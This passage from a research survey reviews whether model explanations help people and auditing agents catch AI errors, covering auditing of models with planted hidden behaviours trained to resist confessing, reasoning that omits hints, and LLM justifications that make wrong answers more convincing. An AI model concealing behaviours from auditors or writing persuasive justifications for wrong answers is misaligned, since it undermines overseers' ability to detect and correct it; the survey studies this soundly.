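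With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, and requires no access to the target's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but gave little benefit overall. For a model biased against AI regulation, they raised success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16, but the text-completion tool succeeded in 15.

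The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped on the easiest group but did slightly more harm than good on the models with the stronger training. A test that uses only one way of planting defects could therefore give a misleading ranking of tools.

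Researchers also need to check that the planted defects actually appear in the models' behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 smaller AuditBench models. Only seven showed the intended behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model.

Planting a hint in a question gives evaluators something known to check a model's written reasoning against. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models on more than 9,000 cases and found that they almost never mentioned the hints unprompted. When required to report hints, the models reported some that weren't there, much as a heatmap can mark a tag the model didn't use.

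### Planted defects and real errors

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this renaming would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal activity had all helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but here they did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the conversation.

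Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word the model has learned to hide. A natural mistake usually depends on something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show that this caused the mistake. The study tests simulatability rather than error detection, but it gives good reason not to assume that success on planted defects will carry over to ordinary mistakes.

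Finding a systematic flaw, such as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, is also a different task from flagging a wrong prediction. Suppose a network predicts "pre-puberty" for every hand X-ray that has a hospital tag, and is right for 200 of the tagged X-rays and wrong for 10. A perfect explanation would highlight the tag all 210 times, but fewer than 5% of those predictions would be wrong. Someone who learned about the flaw could still fix the network, or predict that it will do badly at another hospital.

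*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) comes closer to judging individual predictions. Its method, for classifiers that use both pictures and text, flags predictions whose dependence on one or the other is unusual. At the stricter threshold, the method caught every prediction driven by a planted image marker and 73.8% of those driven by planted text, with no false alarms. A false alarm here means flagging a prediction that did not use the planted shortcut, so flagging a correct prediction that did use it would count as a success.

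A model that relies on a planted shortcut can also make errors when the shortcut is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since there was no patch to highlight. A method that traced the prediction back to regions of the training images located the patch there. This would help a developer who already knew the answer was wrong.

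## Experiments in which people use explanations to find a classifier's errors

Adebayo and colleagues asked their participants to judge whole models, but a user more often must accept or reject a single prediction. Researchers can ask people how convincing or helpful they find an explanation of a prediction, or measure how often people who have seen such explanations recognise wrong predictions.

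### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, gave people both kinds of test. HIVE stands for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all, and compared four ways of explaining an image classifier:

- Grad-CAM's heatmaps mark the places that raise a class's score.
- BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the picture separately for each class, shows the scores as a heatmap, and predicts the class with the highest total.
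- ProtoPNet matches parts of the picture with prototypes, which are small patches of training images that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one is present in the picture.

In the agreement task, a participant sees a photograph and one prediction with its explanation, and says how confident they are that the prediction is right. In the distinction task, the participant sees explanations for four possible classes side by side and picks the class they think is correct, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

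Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that they could measure how much the explanations helped. Someone who reads "guitar" beside a photograph of a guitar can tell that the prediction is right without a heatmap. The researchers also ran many of the tests on bird species that non-experts can't easily tell apart. With the names hidden, a group that saw no explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions, so they compared the results with guessing instead.

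These are the results of the agreement task. The last column is calculated from the other two by treating each answer as a judgment that the prediction is right or wrong.

| Method and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.59 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.60 |
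| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.51 |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, compared with 71% for right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But everyone in the study saw explanations, so it can't show that the explanations made people believe the predictions. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people that gives better evidence of this effect. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even when the decisions were wrong.

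In the distinction task, participants picked the correct class about 40% of the time overall, but their accuracy depended heavily on whether the model was right. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted.

| Method and images | Correct class picked, model right | Correct class picked, model wrong | Model's answer identified, model wrong |
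|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

Participants could have scored the 71.2% for Grad-CAM without any ability to spot errors, because when the model is right, the correct class is also the one it predicts. A participant who could recognise the model's prediction and always picked it would score 100% when the model was right and 0% when it was wrong. The participants seem to have done something like this. When the model misidentified a bird, they could identify its prediction more than half the time, but they found the correct class hardly more often than by guessing. Grad-CAM therefore gave them some ability to identify the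 model's prediction (simulatability) but almost none to detect its errors.

BagNet's results are surprising because its heatmaps contain the whole basis of its prediction. Participants only had to pick the heatmap with the most red to find the model's answer. They succeeded 30.0% of the time when BagNet misclassified a bird, probably because the heatmaps for its top classes look very similar.

ProtoTree's scores for how well a prototype matched the picture had a correlation of only 0.06 with participants' own similarity ratings. Misunderstanding decision trees probably wasn't the cause, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree.

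Hiding the labels lets HIVE test what explanations convey by themselves, but it also limits what we can conclude about their added value. A real user knows that the model's answer is "Savannah sparrow" and can compare the heatmap with what they know about sparrows. In one variation on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues told participants what the photograph really showed, and the participants did slightly worse. This may be because they then chose the heatmap that best outlined the named object, which is not a reliable sign of the correct answer.

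### Highlighted words and the true class of a text

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed separate tasks for three uses of an explanation. They trained one convolutional network to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and another to sort scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. They compared seven explanation methods with two that highlighted words or phrases at random. Online workers judged the reviews, and people with a university background in science or engineering judged the abstracts.

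1. To test whether explanations reveal a bad model, participants saw the words that two networks had relied on and chose the more reasonable network. One of the two was much less accurate.
2. To test whether explanations justify a prediction, participants saw only the three most influential words or phrases and guessed the class. The network was more than 90% confident in all of these predictions, and a guess counted as right if it matched the network's answer.
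3. To test whether explanations help with uncertain predictions, participants saw the network's answer, its probabilities, and the strongest evidence for and against. They then guessed the true class without seeing the text. The network was less than 70% confident in these predictions.

A right answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer scored -1 or -0.5 in the same way. The network had misclassified half of the texts in every task. The table gives average scores for three of the methods on the second and third tasks. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the network's output back through its layers to divide it among the words. The version in the table adds up the scores of neighbouring words to highlight phrases.

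| Texts and method | Matching the prediction, network right | Matching the prediction, network wrong | Finding the true class, network right | Finding the true class, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| Reviews, LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Reviews, LRP phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Papers, random words | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
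| Papers, LIME | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| Papers, LRP phrases | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.60 | −0.26 |

LIME was the best method for justifying predictions, and it justified wrong ones almost as well as right ones. A developer might want this, because a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction can show which words caused the error. But LIME did no better than random words at helping people find the true class. Judging by the scores, which were positive when the network was right and negative when it was wrong, people mostly accepted the network's answer whatever words they saw.

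LRP phrases helped most consistently. On the papers, they averaged 0.17 over right and wrong predictions, compared with 0.01 for random words. The network misclassified one computer science abstract as physics, giving physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science 0.07. Its evidence for physics included the phrases "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". A participant who knew that these terms come from machine learning confidently chose computer science, an answer that the prediction and its probabilities would not have suggested.

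Participants couldn't read the text in this task, so the results don't show whether LRP would help someone who could. The task of choosing between networks gave weaker results. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. On the papers, phrases from LRP and a related method called DeepLIFT scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks were right, but no method was clearly best when both were wrong.

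### Fraud analysts

Online workers may use explanations differently from professionals doing their own job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested three analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each transaction for fraud risk, and the analysts decide the uncertain cases with mid-range scores. They reviewed one set of transactions with only the payment details, another with the details and the model's score, and a third with the details, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, as ranked by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees).

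In the original experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent, far more than normal, and analysts could only approve or decline them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with the same three analysts and new transactions. It kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and added two controls, in which the "explanation" listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

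They also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because mistakes differ in cost. With the values they chose, the measure is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8\,L_{\text{declined}} + 3\,F_{\text{approved}}}{4\,L}$$

Here *L* is the total value of the legitimate transactions, *L*<sub>declined</sub> is the value of those the analysts declined, and *F*<sub>approved</sub> is the value of the frauds they approved. The 4 comes from assuming that a satisfied customer will bring in future business worth three times the current order. Suppose there are nine legitimate orders and one fraudulent order, each for $100. Approving the fraud gives a regret of 300/3,600, or 8.3%, while declining one legitimate order gives 80/3,600, or 2.2%.

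| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Frauds caught, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Score added | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
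| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The model's score made the analysts less accurate in the 2021 study and more accurate in the 2024 repeat. The results for explanations differ less. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the 2021 study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The gain disappeared in the repeat, where explanations made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or the share of frauds caught, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per transaction.

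At the realistic fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

The analysts made much the same decisions with random features as with real explanations, so the content of the explanations seems to have made little difference to those decisions. But the analysts could tell the two apart. With real explanations, the share of decisions they marked "I'm sure" was more than 10 percentage points higher than with the score alone. With random or irrelevant features, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information much worse.

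These results come from only three people, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last. Each condition in the repeat contained only about 75 frauds, so a difference of 10 percentage points in the share caught could be due to chance. The studies can rule out a large benefit in this job but not a small one. They also tested only transactions on which the model had low confidence, so they provide little evidence about its confident mistakes.

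### Checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem unaided. Fok and Weld use this to explain why explanations so often fail to help.

Their main example is a program that determines whether a maze has a path to the exit. If it only outputs "yes", the user has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the path crosses a wall. Computer science has many such problems, in which finding a solution can take far longer than checking one. Checking the drawn path can confirm the "yes" but can't disprove it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

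The explanation also has to match the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the program picks one as the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit isn't enough for the user to check the answer, because they would still have to find the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that the explanation would help if it showed the shortest path to each exit.

Feature attributions mostly describe how a model reached its answer, and a model can reach a wrong answer for a sensible reason, as in the guitar example. Users may also wrongly reject a right answer because the model reached it for a bad reason. A user who avoids that mistake still has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

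Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 published results. They looked for complementary performance, which means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed it. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the model's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, and for some tasks this is a matter of judgement.

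Complementary performance is a different standard from error detection. In one example, a model classifies 10% of pictures correctly, and its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, with the model's help. Perfect error detection raises their accuracy by only 2 points because after rejecting an answer, they still have to find the right one.

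They also object to judging people's trust by whether each answer turned out to be right. If a program is 99.999% accurate and a person is 60% accurate, the person is wise to accept its answers, including the rare wrong one. This objection is fair when judging a single decision, but it matters less when comparing explanations over many predictions, because errors nobody could have foreseen lower every method's score equally.

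HIVE and the fraud studies fit the theory well. A non-expert can't identify a bird's species from a heatmap, and six influential features don't establish that a payment is fraudulent. Some newer experiments used explanations that are easier to check.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, explained predictions by showing three training images from the predicted class. Their 98 participants were native English speakers judging handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The usual method picks the training images most similar to the new one. If the network mistakes a badly written 6 for a 4, this tends to select badly written 4s that look like it, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Ford and Keane instead looked for clear examples of the predicted class by minimising

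$$\sum_i \big\lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \big\rVert^2$$

Here *N* is a training image from class *c*, *P<sub>c</sub>* is a typical image of the class (the median of each pixel), and each mask *M<sup>i</sup>* keeps only a region that matters for recognising the class. Someone who sees three clear 4s next to the badly written 6 can notice that the 6 doesn't belong.

Participants rated how correct each prediction was from 1 to 5. Replacing the usual examples with clear ones lowered the average rating of wrong predictions from 2.83 to 2.49, a statistically significant improvement, but hardly changed the average for right predictions, which went from 4.35 to 4.33. Participants' accuracy over both kinds of prediction rose from 65% to 70%, and they answered about three seconds faster.

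The formula depends on the new image only through its predicted class. The examples mainly remind people what a 4 looks like and show little about how the network made its decision. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that a single decision depends more on whether people can check the answer than on whether the explanation is faithful. But Ford and Keane had no group that saw only the predictions, so their experiment compares two explanations and doesn't measure how much either adds to the prediction alone.

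Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, did include such a group. They tested 705 people on two tasks, sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent and telling two species of sparrow apart. The models first detected six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird, and based their predictions on those. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong. These were the average accuracies:

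| Participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts made little difference overall, but on emails that the model misclassified, people were right 68% of the time with concepts and 55% with only the prediction. This is direct evidence that an explanation can help people resist a model's errors. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and participants never saw the model's confidence, which might have warned them just as well.

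On the sparrows, concepts made no significant difference when the model was wrong. This result fits poorly with a simple version of Fok and Weld's theory, because stripes on a chest are easier to check than a tone of urgency. One possible reason is that people know a lot about fraudulent emails but very little about sparrows, so confirming that the chest is striped doesn't tell them the species.

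People were good at catching wrongly detected concepts. Those who could change the sparrow concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected ones and 5% of the others. For emails, where the concepts are vaguer, the figures were 22% and 9%. About a third of participants never changed anything. Excluding them raised this group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the prediction only, though people who chose to change concepts may simply have been more careful.

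Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, looked at whether people can learn where a model is weak. Their model predicts a quantity, the number of bicycles rented in an hour, rather than a class. They trained it on too little data, and it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two people studied plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Half could question a chatbot built on a language model, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers.

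Afterwards, participants had to pick which of six ranges of a feature, such as wind speed, contained a large model error. Those who had used the chatbot were right 34% of the time and those who had used the fixed list 31%, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant. On questions about how the model behaved, the chatbot group scored 50% and the list group 47%, compared with 20% for guessing.

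People therefore learned something about the model's weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't show that they learned it from the explanations, because everyone saw the plots and also got feedback on practice predictions that included the model's errors. Some may also have relied on common sense, since few people rent bicycles in strong winds. The results are preliminary, and Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group without assistance.

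### Asking people and testing them

Most of these studies also collected ratings, but the ratings predicted performance poorly. Ford and Keane's clear examples made people better at judging predictions but did not change how helpful they found the explanations or how much they trusted the system. The fraud analysts in the 2021 study rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were least accurate with it. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning papers to expert reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped. They were more confident than people who saw none, but made significantly worse decisions.

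Participants in HIVE rated their understanding of the explanations at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and 3.5 after Kim and colleagues told them how they had done. Although the explanations barely helped them find mistakes, participants said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as driving.

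People can also give low ratings to explanations that would help them detect errors. Ford and Keane's participants rated the helpfulness of explanations at 4.3 to 4.4 on average when the prediction was right, and 3.1 to 3.3 when it was wrong. Examples that clearly don't match the new image are a useful warning, but people may find them unhelpful because they expect an explanation to support the answer.

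*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) combines ratings with performance. Its 32 participants saw photographs of products with a model's prediction and explanation, and said whether the prediction was right and whether the explanation helped. The study counts an explanation as effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, and as misleading if they found it helpful but judged the prediction incorrectly. This is better than a rating alone, but the percentages of effective and misleading explanations both depend on the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, and participants find every explanation helpful and accept every prediction, 95% of the explanations count as effective and 5% as misleading, even though nobody has detected an error.

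### The case for testing with people

Supporters of human-centred evaluation want researchers to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Kim and colleagues argue that interpretability is inherently about people, so methods claimed to be interpretable need to be tested with people. Automatic scores measure something else, and in HIVE they were nearly unrelated to participants' judgements. Chen and Talwalkar add that researchers usually design explanation methods to meet narrow technical goals that have little to do with the methods' advertised uses.

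People also bring knowledge that the model and the explanation lack. The participant who recognised "policy gradients" corrected the network using something it had never learned. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A doctor would know at once that something was wrong, whereas a detector would need labelled examples of such errors. An experiment without people does not measure this kind of detection.

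Some explanations are too complex for people to follow. ProtoPNet explains each prediction with ten prototypes, along with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. ProtoTree uses a tree with 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to make one prediction. These explanations were too much for participants in trial runs, so Kim and colleagues showed only the matched patches for ProtoPNet and only the last two decisions for ProtoTree. The trial participants could not have used the full explanations to detect errors, however much information about errors they contained.

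Amarasinghe and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a study to use the real task, real data and the professionals who do the job, and to isolate what the explanation adds. Few studies meet it, partly because professionals have little time to spare. Simpler studies are affordable. For example, one of Kim and colleagues' tests of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 participants.

An explanation may contain information about errors even if people do poorly with it. Ye and Durrett's detector used explanations to find wrong answers after learning from hundreds of labelled examples. Most of the people in these studies had only a few practice examples and got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn which explanations go with mistakes.

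In interviews after the 2024 study, the fraud analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. Chen and colleagues suggested showing how often a model is right when it relies on a given word. This would meet much the same need, but neither fraud study gave the analysts such figures.

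## Whether written justifications help readers catch a language model's wrong answers

A language model's written justification is easier to check than a heatmap in one respect, because it is an argument in ordinary language and a reader can look for a false premise or an arithmetic mistake. But the model usually generates an argument for its answer even when the answer is wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability.

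### Balanced verifiability

In two settings, a rater (a person or another language model) judges whether a model's answers are right. In the answer-only setting, the rater sees the question and the final answer. In the other setting, the rater also sees the justification the model shows its users, but not any hidden reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly from the answer alone. For each cell they calculate the share of correct judgements once the rater has the justification. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four shares:

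$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}})$$

The table explains the four cells with invented scores:

| Cell | Model's answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Score with justification | Score if the rater accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 0.30 | 0 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 0.70 | 0 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | 0.80 | 1 |
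| TP | Right | Accepted | 0.95 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.69 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, a rater can't score well just by trusting an accurate model, because accepting every answer scores 0.50 no matter how often the model is right. Justifications that never changed the rater's mind would also score 0.50, because the rater would repeat every correct verdict and every mistake.

However, a score above 0.50 doesn't prove that the justification helped. Suppose a rater ignores justifications and gets 80% of judgements right in either setting, with random mistakes. The second verdict would then be right about 80% of the time in every cell, giving a balanced verifiability of 0.80. To measure how much the justification helped, we would also need to know how well the same rater does without it.

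### Students and model raters

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for most of their results. To check whether the models could stand in for people, they recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English. They used 40 model answers to competition problems from the MATH500 benchmark. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight different ones without, and had at most four minutes for each.

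Three small commercial models judged all 40 answers twice, once immediately and once after writing down their reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy and their agreement with the students. Cohen's κ is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Raters | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with justification | κ, answer only | κ, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
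| Students | 0.836 | 0.809 | – | – |
| Models, immediate verdict | 0.550 | 0.848 | 0.065 | 0.501 |
| Models, reasoning first | 0.850 | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.488 |

The students did slightly worse with justifications. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 150 judgements in each setting, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. These students could mostly check the answers themselves, so they had little to gain from the justifications.

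The students' results also illustrate the problem with the measure. The 40 items were split equally among the four cells, so the students' accuracy of 0.809 is roughly their balanced verifiability, though the cells were defined by the model raters' verdicts rather than the students' own. The students did no better with justifications than without them, even though 0.809 looks like a good score.

For their main results, Zhu and colleagues let the model raters reason when they saw only an answer but required an immediate verdict when they also saw a justification. They chose this pair of settings because it agreed best with the students. But it changes both whether raters see a justification and whether they can reason, and the result depends on that choice. Justifications added 30 points to accuracy when models gave immediate verdicts in both settings, and 6 points when they reasoned in both.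 With the pair used for the main results, accuracy hardly changed.

The choice also rests on an unfair comparison. Zhu and colleagues had used immediate answer-only verdicts to pick ten items for each cell, so about half of those verdicts were wrong by design, whether the answer was right or wrong. They could not agree much with students who were mostly correct. The κ of 0.065 is therefore weak evidence of how well immediate verdicts would match people's on an ordinary sample.

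A κ of about 0.5 is also not strong evidence that models can replace people. Two accurate raters often agree because both are right. If the students and the chosen model raters had made unrelated mistakes, their accuracies would have produced a κ of roughly 0.47 without justifications and 0.43 with them. The observed values, 0.48 and 0.50, are barely higher. The study therefore provides little evidence that the same justifications mislead both students and models, which matters most in a substitute for human readers. It also tested people only on mathematics, although three of the five benchmarks in the main results concern factual knowledge.

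### More accurate models and preference training

Zhu and colleagues found that, among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower balanced verifiability when the raters were also models. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, and its last two columns give the share of wrong answers that raters caught when they had the justification.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Caught, if accepted from the answer alone | Caught, if rejected from the answer alone |
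|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 60% | 76% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 51% | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 16% | 36% |

For DeepSeek-V3, when raters had rejected a wrong answer shown without a justification, they rejected the same answer only 26% of the time when it came with one. The justifications may have persuaded them, but the low rate could also be because the raters no longer had the chance to reason before giving a verdict.

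The trend may also arise because the errors themselves differ. A model that is right 98% of the time probably fails only on the hardest questions, where small model raters will also do poorly, and some of its few "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. At that accuracy, a 200-question benchmark yields only about four errors, so these scores depend on very few questions. The trend also has exceptions. On MATH500, Llama 4 Maverick was 90% accurate and had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models, 0.833.

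Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu and OLMo2 through their training. Both models first learned to imitate example answers and then went through preference training, which rewards answers that judges prefer. On GSM8K, preference training lowered Tulu's score from 0.717 to 0.602 on wrong answers that raters had accepted after seeing only the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made all the answers more fluent and so removed clues that something was wrong.

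That drop isn't convincing on its own, because the finished Tulu model's scores in the same cell on the same benchmark differed by more than the drop across three parts of the study (0.656, 0.506 and 0.424). Its balanced verifiability also varied, from 0.839 to 0.757.

The pattern across both models and four benchmarks is better evidence. After the models' preference training, raters in all eight comparisons caught fewer of the wrong answers they had rejected when they saw only the answer, and accepted more of the right answers they had first rejected. In six comparisons, they also caught fewer of the wrong answers they had first accepted. Raters seem to have become more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The average doesn't show this because gains on right answers offset losses on wrong ones, and balanced verifiability rose in six of the eight comparisons.

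### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Experiments with people give more direct evidence of persuasion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults to answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. They registered their design and analysis plan in advance. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. One question was whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water.

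Theta was right half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
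|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But participants never did much better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. They started below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, because the questions were tricky and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

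An explanation can make errors harder to catch and still improve people's answers overall. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%. The entire gain would have come from people accepting more right answers, though they would also have accepted a few more wrong ones. A study of an accurate model could therefore miss a loss in error detection if it reported only overall accuracy.

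Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who opened sources may simply have been more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which links from a language model aren't always.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Visible contradictions seem to help readers catch wrong answers, though participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so differences between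 the questions may account for part of the gap.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, reasoning traces made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning repetitive and hard to follow. They looked for errors partly by searching the web or comparing the text with what they already knew.

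### Length and expressed confidence

A model's confidence score can indicate that an answer may be wrong when the model's explanation does not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap by asking 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation but not its confidence score. Two older models answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a third model answered trivia questions.

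The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Few participants knew the subjects well. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones, and both made people more confident than a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." But participants were no better at recognising right answers with the long explanations (0.54) than with the bare sentence (0.57). Both figures are low partly because the expressed certainty was unrelated to the model's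 actual confidence.

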